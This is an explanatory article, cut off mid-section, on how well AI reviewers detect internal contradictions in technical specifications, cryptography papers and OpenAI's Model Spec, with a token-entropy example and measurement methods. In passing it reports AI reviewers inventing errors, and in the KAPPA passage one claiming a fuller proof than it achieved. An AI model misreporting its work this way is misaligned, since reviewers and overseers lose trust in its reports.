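# Can AI reviewers catch internal inconsistencies in technical specifications and audit claims?

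## What an internal inconsistency is and how detection is measured

A technical specification defines how a system must behave. Phones, web servers and computer chips from different makers work together because their engineers follow the same specifications, and security teams read them to learn what a design should withstand. Most contain definitions and formulas, which fix what the terms mean, and rules for what engineers must build. Worked examples apply the rules to particular numbers. Security claims list the attacks that the design resists, often with a number. A review of the document adds an audit claim, which is a statement that somebody has checked or verified something, or found it free of some kind of fault.

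An internal inconsistency is a set of two or more statements, in one document or set of documents, that cannot all be true or cannot all be obeyed. Finding one used to require a person to read closely. Now the reader is often an AI reviewer, a language model instructed to find faults, working alone or inside a larger program. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes AI review of scientific papers as already running at production scale. Such a review deserves trust to the extent that the reviewer finds real contradictions and does not pass confidently written documents that are wrong, so both rates need to be measured.

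### An example: the access token

Suppose a specification for a web service describes its access tokens. An access token is a string of random characters that a server hands to a program after login. Whoever presents the string gets in, so it has to be hard to guess. Four passages in the document deal with this:

- a formula: the strength of a token, in bits, is its length times the base-2 logarithm of the number of symbols in the alphabet;
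- a rule: servers issue tokens of 16 characters from an alphabet of 32 symbols;
- a worked example: 16 characters from 64 symbols give 16 × 6 = 96 bits;
- a security claim: tokens have a strength of 128 bits against guessing.

A strength of *n* bits means there are 2^*n* equally likely tokens, so a single guess succeeds with probability 2^-*n*. Because the base-2 logarithm of 32 is 5, the rule gives 16 × 5 = 80 bits. Three pairs of passages conflict, and some are harder to spot than others.

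| Passages in conflict | Figures | What a reader must do |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and worked example | 32 symbols against 64 | Recognise that the example illustrates this rule, then compare the alphabets |
| Worked example and security claim | 96 bits against 128 | Compare two printed results, perhaps many pages apart |
| Rule and security claim | 80 bits against 128 | Apply the formula to the rule, obtain a number printed nowhere in the document, and compare it with the claim |

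The formula and the multiplication in the worked example are each correct, so a reader who checks one passage at a time will miss the inconsistency. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research indicating that people struggle to notice contradictions in unfamiliar texts, especially when the conflicting sentences are far apart.

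Changing 64 to 32 in the worked example gives 80 bits and makes it agree with the rule, but the security claim is still wrong because reaching 128 bits with 32 symbols takes 26 characters. A reader can't tell from the document alone whether the tokens were meant to be longer or the claim more modest.

An audit report might then include the sentence "We verified the token calculation and found no errors." That sentence is true if the auditors recomputed 16 × 6 and got 96. But a customer who reads it as support for the 128 bits gains false reassurance, which is confidence that the check doesn't justify.

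Something similar happened in a real standard. FAPI, a security profile from the OpenID Foundation for banking and other sensitive services, builds on OAuth 2.0, the common Internet standard for access tokens. Heenan (2018), in *Requirement on token lengths may less than core OAuth requires*, pointed out that FAPI required tokens of at least 128 bits. OAuth requires an attacker's chance of guessing a token to be at most 2^-128 and recommends at most 2^-160. He considered the FAPI rule too weak because 128 bits of plain ASCII text carry less than 112 bits of randomness.

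A change merged that June, *Bring access token requirements inline with RFC6749 section 10.10* (2018), made the recommended limit compulsory and added a worked example "to avoid misinterpretation of the requirement". The example assumes a server that issues about a million (2^20) tokens. An attacker needs to guess only one of them, so each token needs 160 + 20 = 180 bits. A later wording of the rule, quoted in an issue titled *FAPI-R*, combined a minimum of 128 bits of entropy with a guessing probability of at most 2^-160. A token with only 128 bits cannot meet that limit. Another issue, *128 bits of entropy cannot give probability of guessing below 2^-160*, reports this conflict, and the discussion under it quotes a replacement text that contains neither number.

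### Contradictions and their neighbours

For rules, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, give an exact definition. They wrote it for rulebooks that govern AI behaviour, but it fits other specifications. Every rule has a precondition P, which determines when it applies, and a postcondition Q, which must then hold. Two rules of equal authority are inconsistent if

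∃s: P₁(s, C) ∧ P₂(s, C) ∧ UNSAT(Q₁(s, C), Q₂(s, C)).

This means that there is a feasible situation *s* in which both rules apply and no behaviour satisfies both, even after the reader has taken the rules' combined context C into account. In the token document, the situation is an ordinary login. The server must issue a token of 16 characters drawn from 32 symbols, and no such token can have the required 128 bits of strength.

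If the specification gave the security section precedence wherever it differs from the rules, an engineer would know which statement to follow. If the worked example began "for services that use the extended alphabet of 64 symbols", it would no longer conflict with the rule. Xie and colleagues observe that examples and exceptions elsewhere in a document routinely resolve such apparent conflicts, so a reviewer that sees only the rules will report conflicts that the rest of the text settles.

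Several other faults resemble inconsistencies but need different checks. One is a gap, a case the specification doesn't cover. The token formula holds only if the server picks every character at random with equal probability, and the example document never requires that. A server could follow every rule and still issue guessable tokens by deriving them from the clock. No two sentences conflict, so a search for contradictory pairs would miss the gap. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (Dang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes gaps from forks, which are cases where a text allows several incompatible behaviours, and notes that a gap offers no keyword or malformed structure to search for.

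A mismatch between a specification and its code lies outside the document. Suppose the authors fix every inconsistency and settle on 26-character tokens, but a programmer then truncates the tokens to 16 characters to fit a database column. The specification is sound, so a reviewer who has only the specification cannot discover the error in the program.

Finally, a document can be consistent and insecure. If the rule, the example and the security claim all say 80 bits, comparing them reveals no inconsistency, but an attacker's guess is 2^48 times (about 280 trillion times) as likely to succeed as OAuth allows. A reader needs outside knowledge or an actual attack to find this flaw. If the document also declares that it conforms to OAuth, then it and the OAuth specification, taken together, are inconsistent. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) measures the ability to attack, using 191 tasks in which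 a model tries to break real cryptographic schemes. Good results there would not show that the same model can notice when one passage says 96 and another says 128.

### Recall, precision and localisation

Recall is the share of the real faults that a reviewer reports. Precision is the share of its reports that are real faults. If a reviewer reports two of the three conflicts in the token document and also complains that the word "symbol" has no definition, although page 3 defines it, its recall and precision are both two out of three. The two figures are equal here only by coincidence. A reviewer that objects to every sentence has perfect recall but poor precision, while one that reports only a single obvious conflict has perfect precision but poor recall.

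A reviewer also has to point to the faulty passage, a task researchers call localisation. Tan and colleagues define detection as producing two outputs, a yes-or-no verdict on the document and the set of sentences that conflict. They argue that a correct verdict without the right sentences is no help, since the user cannot check it. They measure recall and precision on the sentences and add a stricter measure, "evidence hit", which requires the reviewer to return every conflicting sentence. Suppose a token document has 40 sentences, three of them in conflict. A reviewer that returns only two of the three, the worked example and the security claim, has an evidence precision of 100%, a recall of 67% and no hit. One that returns all 40 sentences scores a hit and a recall of 100%, but a precision of 7.5%.

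Test designers have to guard against that last strategy. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) limits a model to ten excerpts, ranked by importance, none longer than the longest passage that actually contains the error.

### Planted errors and natural errors

To compute recall, a tester must know all the faults in advance, so the usual solution is to plant them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers and counted how many each system caught. He concludes that this makes recall measurable, but not precision. The papers also had uncatalogued faults of their own, so a comment that matched no planted error could still have been right.

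Zubeldia and colleagues also measure false alarms by giving each reviewer an unaltered copy of every paper. Anything the reviewer flags there is only a candidate false alarm, because the unaltered papers are real preprints and may contain real mistakes. The researchers then use model panels, computer algebra or short programs, depending on the type of complaint, to determine which flags are wrong.

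Recall on planted errors also depends heavily on who planted them. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models caught nearly everything, so he made subtler errors, many of them by deleting text. Xi et al. used language models to write the errors and threw out any that the same model could then find; after this and earlier filters, 39% of the errors from one model and 7% from the other remained. A recall of 40% on a set like that reflects both the reviewer and the filter, so it is a poor guide to how many ordinary slips the reviewer would catch in an ordinary document. Litvak and Zubeldia et al. both caution that their planted errors may not match the mix that authors produce unaided.

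Natural errors, the ones authors made themselves, can be used to measure precision but not recall. Experts check each error reported in a published document, and precision is the share they confirm. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) did this for 316 reports on published AI papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. They could not measure recall on the same papers, because nobody knows how many mistakes remain unreported, so they planted 90 errors in other copies to measure it.

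Lists of corrected errors are only a partial solution to the problem, because they contain only faults that people have already found. The public errata for internet standards do include some slips that a reviewer ought to catch. One standard gives the number of a message option as 51 instead of 53, and another says "larger" instead of "smaller". But a model may have seen the passage or its correction in training. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that a search for 2,321 verified errata in a sample of web text found 60 of the erroneous passages still in circulation. Retracted papers are no easier to use because, as Xi and colleagues point out, the retraction notes often do not specify the error.

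### Why prose has no crash test

Software security has an advantage over document review because a monitoring tool can mechanically detect when a program writes to memory it should not touch. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concentrated on such bugs in a search of open-source code because they are relatively easy to validate. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier model's 112 bug reports on the Firefox browser were all genuine, and credits tools that separate real memory bugs from invented ones. The team lacks this near-perfect check for logic bugs, where the code runs normally but departs from its specification.

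A prose specification cannot even be run. A server built to the token rule issues 80-bit tokens for years without an error. Testing the server does not help much, because the tests take their thresholds from the text. In the discussion of the issue *128 bits of entropy cannot give probability of guessing below 2^-160*, the FAPI test suite's maintainer says the suite fails a server whose tokens have fewer than 128 bits, or about 21 characters. A server with 22-character tokens would pass that check and still miss the 2^-160 limit on guessing probability in the same rule.

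Software can do some of the checking. A reader first has to establish that the rule, the formula and the claim concern the same quantity, which is the hard part. A one-line program can then show that 80 is less than 128. The reviewing system that Zubeldia and colleagues built extracts mathematical and numerical statements from a paper and checks them with computer algebra and executed code, but complaints about mathematics were still the main source of false alarms across the systems they tested. Translating the whole specification into a formal language would allow a complete mechanical check, but Xie and colleagues argue that for AI rulebooks the translation flattens distinctions such as those between "may", "should" and "must". The translation might therefore introduce a contradiction that the original specification doesn't contain.

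So in most cases another reader, human or machine, has to confirm a reported contradiction. Confirming that a reviewer was right to report nothing is even harder.

### What a clean report is worth

A clean report is a review that reports no fault. Its value can be calculated, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 50 of 100 specifications contain a contradiction. The reviewer flags 40% of the flawed documents and 10% of the sound ones, which makes 20 correct flags and 5 false alarms. Its precision is 20 out of 25, or 80%, which will impress anyone who follows up its flags.

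The other 75 documents receive clean reports, but only 45 of them are sound and 30 are flawed. A clean report therefore lowers the chance that a document contains a contradiction from 50% to 40%, so the document's owner learns only a little from it. This can't be inferred from the precision of 80%.

The result also depends on how common flaws are in the first place. The same reviewer, with the same two rates, produces very different clean reports in different piles of documents:

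| Flawed documents per 100 | Precision of the flags | Clean reports | Clean reports on flawed documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 87 | 6 (7%) |
| 50 | 80% | 75 | 30 (40%) |
| 90 | 97% | 63 | 54 (86%) |

Precision is highest in the bottom row, but a clean report there is nearly worthless. That row may be the realistic one for long technical documents, at least if minor slips count, because the checker that Bianchi and colleagues built flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of 2,500 published papers. Higher recall makes clean reports more reliable. If the reviewer in the middle row caught 90% of the flawed documents, only 5 of its 50 clean reports would be mistaken.

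These figures count documents rather than faults, and a flagged document may contain faults that the reviewer missed. In the token example, a reviewer that reports only the mismatch between 32 and 64 symbols has still flagged the document correctly. Fixing only the alphabet would leave the false claim of 128 bits in the next edition.

### The missing benchmark

As of December 2026 there appears to be no public benchmark that checks a single specification's formulas, worked examples and security claims against one another. The nearest is in *SpecRead* (Huang and Liu, 2026), which uses passages from the documentation of OpenTitan, an open-source project for security chips. It made one change to each of 171 passages: changing a number, reversing a rule, making a table disagree with the prose, or deleting a condition. It also included 41 genuine passages that look suspicious but are consistent.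 A model earns credit on an altered passage only if it reports a contradiction and cites the right place.

Huang and Liu ran the full test on one small model, Ministral-3B. It reported a contradiction in all 171 altered passages but located only 82 of them correctly, and it also reported one in 21 of the 41 consistent passages. If only the verdicts are scored, recall is 100% and precision is 89%, but precision is that high only because altered passages outnumber consistent ones four to one. One item is close to the token example. Its altered text gave 9, 11 and 12 rounds of encryption, which conflicted with cycle counts of 12, 14 and 16. The model quoted the altered figures but paired them with an unrelated sentence about throughput. A model this small is a poor guide to what the leading systems of late 2026 can do, and the test contains no security claims like the one in the token example.

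Other benchmarks test related tasks. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tests financial documents for conflicting statements, inconsistent figures and wrong calculations. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) examines the quality of software requirements and finds that one model's detection rate varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.08. *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes checks across pairs of design documents, such as a process named "execute" in one and "execution" in the other. None of them requires a reader to combine a formula from one section with a rule in another and compare the result with a guarantee about attackers. Evidence on how well AI reviewers would do that has to come from similar tasks in cryptography, AI rulebooks, network standards, research papers and code.

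## A cryptography paper whose construction did not meet its own definition

On 26 December 2025 Guan and Yogev (2025) submitted a preprint called "SNARGs for NP from LWE" to the Cryptology ePrint Archive, a public server for cryptography papers. It claimed a result that researchers had sought for decades. A few days later Guan wrote on X that the paper had a bug and that she and Yogev did not know how to fix it. The paper now claims less and is called *Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir*.

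A language model at Google found that the paper's construction had a weaker property than its definition required. Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) describe the episode in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, as one of many case studies of AI in research. Guan and Yogev wrote the chapter on it with David Woodruff, so the account comes partly from the people who made the error.

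### What the paper claimed

A SNARG, or succinct non-interactive argument, is a short piece of data that convinces a verifier that a statement is true. A prover does a large computation to produce the SNARG, and the verifier checks it in far less time than it would take to repeat the computation. For example, a smartphone could hand heavy work to a cloud server and get back the result with a SNARG, so the phone's owner need not trust the server. "Non-interactive" means that the prover sends a single message and the verifier asks no questions. The essential security property is soundness, which means that no attacker with realistic computing power can get the verifier to accept a SNARG for a false statement.

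NP is the class of statements that are easy to check given the right evidence. "This sudoku has a solution" is one of them, because a completed grid is easy to check. LWE (learning with errors) is the problem of recovering a secret from many linear equations when each contains a small random error. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers cannot solve it efficiently.

The word "from" in the original title means that anyone able to forge a SNARG could also solve LWE, so confidence in LWE carries over to the SNARG. Earlier SNARGs for NP needed more than LWE. The most efficient ones treat a hash function as if it were perfectly random, which no real hash function is. Others depend on "non-falsifiable" assumptions, which Mohnblatt (2026), in *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, describes with some simplification as assumptions that no computation could show to be false. The rest use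 indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful but hugely inefficient way of scrambling programs. Newer work still involves some compromise. Hsieh, Jain and colleagues, in *SNARGs for NP from Unprovability of Mathematical Theorems*, combine LWE with several other assumptions, one of which is new. A SNARG for all of NP from LWE alone would have been a major advance, and Mohnblatt, who writes for the security firm zkSecurity, recalls that the community celebrated the claimed result.

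### The mismatch, step by step

The design follows a recipe by the cryptographer Silvio Micali, which Guan and Yogev, in *SNARGs for NP via Fiat–Shamir in the Plain Model*, a later revision of the paper, explain in detail:

1. The prover writes a long proof in a special format that lets a verifier check it by reading only a few randomly chosen positions.
2. The prover computes a short commitment to the long proof, which works like a fingerprint.
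3. A hash function turns the commitment into a choice of positions, so that no verifier has to pick them.
4. The prover reveals what the long proof contains at those positions, with evidence that the contents fit the commitment.

The difficulty is in step 2. A commitment is much shorter than the proof, so many long proofs share the same commitment. When the statement is false, any single long proof passes the check for only a few choices of positions. If the commitment fixed one proof, those choices would form a small, fixed set, and cryptographers can build a hash function from LWE that avoids such a set. Because many proofs share the commitment, there is no fixed set to avoid.

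Guan and Yogev's solution was a digest they call a shadow, which is much shorter than the proof but holds enough information to predict whether the verifier would accept for a given choice of positions. They also designed a commitment that fixes the shadow, although it is too short to fix the whole proof. Because the commitment fixes a single shadow, there is only one small set of lucky choices, which the hash function can avoid.

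But the verifier reads only a few opened positions of the proof, not the shadow, and many long proofs have the same contents at those positions. The security argument therefore needs a guarantee that all these proofs lead to the same shadow. The paper called this guarantee consistency and listed it as Property 3 of Definition 4.1.

Computing a shadow involves some random choices. Write F(Π; γ) for the shadow of a long proof Π computed with random choices γ. For any two valid proofs Π and Π′ with the same contents at the opened positions, the definition required

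F(Π; γ) = F(Π′; γ) for every γ.

The construction in Section 4.3 of the paper guaranteed only that

F(Π; γ) = F(Π′; γ) with high probability over the choice of γ.

In a toy example far cruder than the real construction, two 1,000-bit proofs are identical except at position 417, which the verifier does not open. The shadow is a single bit, copied from the position given by a random γ. The two shadows agree for 999 of the 1,000 possible values of γ and differ when γ is 417. This violates the definition, which requires agreement for every γ, even though the shadows agree with a probability of 99.9%.

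An attacker who must choose the two proofs before γ is drawn gets different shadows once in a thousand attempts, but one who can choose γ, or who learns it before picking the proofs, gets them every time. Woodruff and colleagues explain that the construction let an attacker search for bad values of γ and so break the link between a proof and its shadow. The security argument had assumed that an opened commitment has exactly one well-defined shadow. Without that assumption, the set of lucky choices is no longer fixed, and the argument can no longer turn a forged SNARG into a solution of LWE.

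The same authors conclude that an attacker could forge an argument for a false statement, though they do not present a forgery. The proof of the main theorem certainly fails. That alone does not show that the scheme is broken, but it removes the paper's main result. Anyone can propose a SNARG and hope that it is secure, so the contribution was supposed to be the proof that this one was.

The definition states a sensible requirement and the construction has a useful property, but the claim that the construction satisfies the definition is false. Likewise, the formula and the multiplication in the previous section's access-token example were each correct on their own. To find the fault, a reviewer has to remember the word "every" from the definition while reading the construction, work out what the construction guarantees, and check whether the security proof relies on the part of the definition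 that the construction doesn't meet.

### How the review ran

Woodruff and colleagues ran the review to test what AI models can do in theoretical computer science. They used an internal Google model, which in most of their case studies was an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. This version explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers, and Google had trained it further on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving.

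They avoided a simple request to check the proof, because in their experience such prompts often lead to superficial reviews or invented errors. Their prompt prescribed five steps instead:

1. Write a review that only identifies errors and suggests improvements.
2. Criticise that review: verify every derivation, look for hallucinations, and make sure that each alleged error has substance.
3. Write a revised review.
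4. Criticise the revised review as well, and check that it covers the whole paper, including the appendices.
5. Write the final review.

Another block of instructions, the "rigor text", let the model call a proof complete only if it had verified every step. Otherwise it had to use the label "Structured Partial Progress" and tag each gap or unproven assumption. Google has also used this approach to give early feedback to authors submitting papers to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

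The final review described the consistency gap as a fatal flaw because the soundness proof relied on the stronger property. The team sent the critique to two cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, who examined both the paper and the model's output. They confirmed that the gap was real and that the main theorem does not hold without perfect consistency. They also found some "noise" in the output, where the model had flagged less relevant issues. Because the review named the two conflicting passages, Jain and Jin could check the main claim directly. Guan and Yogev then accepted the finding.

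It is less clear whether the rounds of self-criticism made the difference. Woodruff and colleagues call the protocol critical to the result, but they do not report what the same model produced on this paper with a plain prompt. Earlier research gives some reason to doubt the protocol's role. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of AI systems that search for proofs, cites a 2024 finding by Huang and colleagues that self-correction fails on reasoning tasks when the model gets no outside feedback. That finding may not apply here, because the models were much older and correcting one's own answer differs from criticising someone else's paper.

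zkSecurity uses a similar loop in its tool for auditing code, where one wave of agents reports problems and another reviews the reports. Mohnblatt writes that this seemed to work better when a different agent, or a different model, did the reviewing. He adds that nobody knows why this happens, or whether it happens at all. In the SNARG case the model reviewed its own review. It may have needed the procedure, or it may simply have been strong enough to spot the flaw without it.

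### How the authors corrected the paper

Guan and Yogev first added a note in red to the preprint, stating that the proof of the main theorem had a gap, and later rewrote the paper. The archive lists eight revisions, the last from 27 September 2026, and their titles and assumptions show how the claim changed.

| Version | Title | What the SNARG for NP rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Original, December 2025 | SNARGs for NP from LWE | LWE alone |
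| Later revision, undated | SNARGs for NP via Fiat–Shamir in the Plain Model | LWE and indistinguishability obfuscation |
| Revision of 27 September 2026 | Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir | LWE and a special commitment scheme, which the authors can build only from strong assumptions |

In the undated revision, the definition of consistency still covers every γ, but it no longer requires the two shadows to be identical. They only have to predict the same verdicts for the opened positions. This is easier to satisfy, since identical shadows always predict the same verdict and different shadows sometimes do.

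The construction changed as well. The new version groups all the original verifier's possible choices into blocks. A new verifier picks one block at random and accepts only if the original verifier would accept for every choice in it. The shadow is the list of the new verifier's decisions, one for each block. If two proofs match at every position the new verifier reads for some block, their lists have the same decision for that block, even if the lists differ elsewhere. Computing the list involves no randomness, so there is no bad γ for an attacker to find.

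Guan and Yogev relaxed the definition and strengthened the construction, but still did not recover the original theorem. The difficulty now lies in the commitment, which has to fix the shadow. In the undated revision, they build a suitable commitment with indistinguishability obfuscation, but SNARGs based on obfuscation had existed since 2014. They describe their contribution more narrowly, as the first demonstration that Micali's recipe can work with a concrete hash function instead of an idealised one.

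### One published success

The case is useful evidence about AI reviewers because the error occurred naturally and the paper was only days old, so the model's training data cannot have included a correction.

The dates also weaken the comparison with people. Mohnblatt describes the flaw as one "that humans missed", but human readers had had the preprint for only a few days, around New Year. Perhaps a specialist would have found it in January.

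The bigger problem is selection. Woodruff and colleagues collected successful collaborations, and they do not report how many other papers the model reviewed with this prompt or how many flawed ones it passed. A single hit is not enough to estimate recall. Precision is just as uncertain because, as Mohnblatt points out, the account does not make clear whether the less relevant issues, the "noise", were true but minor or simply false. That matters a great deal to whoever reads the review, because an expert could easily pick out one fatal flaw among three trivial remarks but could need weeks to find one among thirty plausible but mistaken objections.

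Mohnblatt asks whether the technique works reliably on a large sample of papers and what its false-positive rate is. Outsiders cannot check this by repeating the original review, because Google has published neither the model nor the rigor text.

Related work suggests that false alarms could be common. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) tested whether two models could tell when the machine-readable version of a mathematics problem fails to match the original wording. Both had high recall but low precision. They were much better at noticing mismatched definitions, where the discrepancy is often explicit, than at judging whether a formula preserves the intended meaning. The SNARG flaw involves both kinds of problem. The difference between "every" and "with high probability" is plain once a reader has worked out what the construction guarantees, but recognising it as fatal required understanding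 the soundness proof.

*KAPPA* (2026) is a system that combines AI agents with machine-checked proofs. Its developers ran it on the uncorrected versions of three published statistics papers, and it located each published error at the step identified in the correction. The same model working as a single agent, with the same proof-checking software, also found those errors, but it missed other problems in the longest paper and sometimes reported that it had proved a result when it had proved only a narrower one. The developers checked seven papers in all, which they consider too few to estimate error rates.

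### Other constructions that fell short of their claims

Olejnik, in *AI grinding*, describes a less orderly way of searching cryptography papers. A model proposes large numbers of possible weaknesses in a published construction, and the researcher trusts none of them until a test has confirmed it. Most of the ideas fail. Olejnik has no doctorate in cryptography or mathematics, and for part of the work he joined forces with Bartosz Naskrecki, who knows more algebra. They found faults in several published constructions. Three of these involve quite different kinds of claim:

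- **A security reduction.** A paper on fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, claimed a reduction from Ring-LWE, a relative of LWE. The reduction does not preserve the distribution of random errors as the paper says it does, and the scheme loses its protection for a whole family of settings that the paper's own conditions permit.
- **Privacy against coercion.** An electronic voting protocol relies on voters being able to produce convincing fake receipts. For every permitted parameter, the fake receipts differ statistically from genuine ones.
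- **Binding.** A commitment scheme should prevent anyone from changing the committed message later. Under this scheme's verification rule, the same commitment can be opened to any message.

All three have the same form as the conflict between 80 and 128 bits in the token example, which a reader can find only by working out what the rules imply.

The journal *IACR Communications in Cryptology* published the paper on homomorphic encryption in August, three months after submission. Olejnik began examining the published paper that month, and the failure emerged on the first day. His cases suggest that the SNARG flaw was not an isolated case, at least for claims of this type. Many of them are also easier to confirm than the SNARG flaw, because a short computation can show that a scheme fails at particular parameters. Olejnik says that AI sometimes succeeds almost immediately when results can be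 verified this way.

His account doesn't supply the missing rates, however, because it omits how many papers he searched without finding anything and how many flawed papers the model let through. He says only that most of the ideas were rejected, and he warns that AI can be "fluent, fast and wrong". He and Naskrecki used their own tests to remove those errors before publishing. Someone who used the same model as a reviewer without those tests would have received all of the errors.

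### A weakness that no contradiction revealed

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, designed to prove who sent a message even when attackers have quantum computers. It had reached the third round of a selection process run by NIST, the US standards institute. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported on 28 July that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on HAWK, which halves its effective key size. For the small version, HAWK-256, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength. According to NIST, the submission team has withdrawn HAWK from the process.

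The estimated strength of the HAWK scheme was based on the best attack known at the time. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in the underlying mathematical structure would enable an attack, but they had left open whether HAWK's structure had a symmetry that could be found efficiently. The model found one. The attack did not depend on any conflict between passages of the HAWK specification, so a search for contradictions would not have revealed the symmetry.

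The search was also very different from a document review. Experts had missed the attack in two rounds of scrutiny over two years. Several copies of the model worked together for about 60 hours, reading the literature and running experiments, which cost roughly $100,000. One copy rejected the decisive idea as infeasible before another made it work. Models taking *CryptanalysisBench* have a further advantage because their instructions state that an efficient break exists, while a reviewer of a specification has to decide when to stop looking without knowing whether there is anything to find.

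The results took very different amounts of effort to confirm. The HAWK attack runs from start to finish on a computer, so it is easy to see that it works. Anthropic's researchers also used the model to improve an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, but that attack requires far too much computation to run. The model developed the idea in a week. Two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct.

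After its first runs on AES, the model wrote that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find", since no block cipher has received more study. A researcher told it to try harder and look for new ideas. It then found an attack on 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The model may have been right that there was nothing easy to find, but it would have been a mistake to read its first message as evidence that no better attack existed.

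## Conflicting rules in OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is a rulebook from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for how its models should behave. It covers subjects from weapons and privacy to tone of voice. Olejnik could refute some cryptographic constructions with a short computation, but the Model Spec's rules are written in ordinary English and can't be refuted that way.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists among its drafting principles that the rules should be "fully consistent with one another". That is hard to achieve in a long document with text from dozens of people. Consistency matters because OpenAI also measures how well its models comply with the Spec, and no model can follow two rules that conflict. OpenAI reports overall compliance rates between 72% for GPT-4o and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking.

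Xie and colleagues searched the 18 August 2026 release of the Model Spec for conflicting rules. Their program, VeriSpec, uses a language model to compare the rules. It flagged 13 possible inconsistencies, and the researchers confirmed five.

### How authority levels settle conflicts

Many conflicts between rules are deliberate, and the Spec handles them by ranking its rules. In the 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the section a rule appears in determines which of five authority levels it has. The last column shows how many rules Xie and colleagues extracted at each level from the 2026 release.

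| Level | Who can override the rule | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | 190 |
| System | OpenAI, through a system message | 15 |
| Developer | Developers who build products on the models | 5 |
| User | Developers and users, by explicit instruction | 87 |
| Guideline | Developers and users, even by implication | 108 |

When two instructions conflict, their ranking determines which one the model should follow. The model should refuse a user's request for help with making a bomb because a root rule forbids it. If a user asks the model to make fun of him, it should comply, because the rule against abuse is only a user-level default.

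Xie and colleagues therefore count a conflict as a defect only if both rules have the same authority (A₁ = A₂). Their full definition adds this condition to the earlier formula, which requires a feasible situation where both rules apply and no behaviour satisfies both, even when the rules are read with the surrounding text.

A change in the ranking can create or remove a defect even when the rules stay the same. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the top two levels had equal authority until September 2025, when the company placed the top level above the system level. A conflict between rules at those two levels would have met the definition of a defect before that change, but not after.

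Conflicts between rules at the same level are harder to resolve. When two messages in a conversation have equal authority, the later one takes precedence, but that doesn't rank two sections of the Spec itself. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. The user level, which contains most of the rules on honesty and accuracy, has no such general fallback.

### The broken-code example

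The study's main example involves two user-level rules: a model that transforms a text must not change anything it wasn't asked to change, and code meant for use should typically run without syntax errors.

Suppose a developer's program sends the model code that is missing a closing bracket, with instructions to add explanatory comments and return only the code. The model can add only the comments and return code with a syntax error, or it can also insert the bracket, which nobody requested. In a chat, it could mention the missing bracket below the code, but the Spec tells it to follow transformation instructions "without comment" when a program will consume the output.

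The October 2025 version has a closely relevant worked example, but a reader could cite it for both sides. A developer asks for type labels in a function that should find the smallest number in a list. The function starts its search from zero, so it wrongly returns zero whenever all the numbers are positive. The approved response adds the labels and leaves the bug in place, which suggests that the model should also leave the bracket out. But the buggy function still runs, so the rule about syntax errors does not apply. The approved response also changes 0 to 0.0 to make the labels correct, even though the developer did not ask for that change.

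Xie and colleagues count the case as an inconsistency because nothing in the text gives one rule precedence. A sceptic could reply that "typically" allows exceptions, including code that was already broken. The model could then leave the code alone and obey both rules. The conflict also disappears if the developer explicitly forbids other changes, since an explicit instruction overrides a user-level default. Whether the rules conflict therefore depends partly on how "typically" is read, unlike the comparison of 80 bits with 128.

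### Why bare rules cause false alarms

For other pairs of rules, the surrounding text does settle the conflict. One root rule in the October 2025 version forbids the model to respond to requests for private information about people. Another requires it to comply when users ask it to transform material they have supplied. Suppose a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table of names, class years and phone numbers. A reviewer who knows only the two rules would see a conflict at the root level, the highest, and might conclude that the model should refuse, because it defaults to inaction when root rules conflict.

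The Spec includes a worked example of exactly this request, in which the table is the approved response and a refusal is a violation. The stated reason is that a user who already has the information gains little from seeing it in another format.

OpenAI uses few worked examples, and many of them are near difficult decision boundaries, where two rules are most likely to seem incompatible, so a reviewer who skips them misses guidance where it is most needed. VeriSpec therefore supplies each rule with the examples, exceptions and definitions that bear on it.

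### How VeriSpec searches

Another way to look for conflicts is to observe what models do. Xie and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Zhang and others, who gave leading models scenarios with competing values and measured how much they disagreed. Disagreement can point to a flaw in a specification, but it can also come from differences in training. And if every model happens to resolve a conflict in the same way, there is no disagreement to observe. VeriSpec examines only the text, in three steps:

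1. A coding agent turns each principle into a rule with an authority level, a precondition and a postcondition. The Spec yielded 405 rules.
2. The program sorts the rules by level and by topic, such as "output format adherence", and merges small groups with related ones. This produced 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules, each at a single level.
3. A language model, Claude Opus 5, examines each group. To report a pair of rules, it must describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules apply and cannot both be satisfied, and argue that the context does not resolve the conflict.

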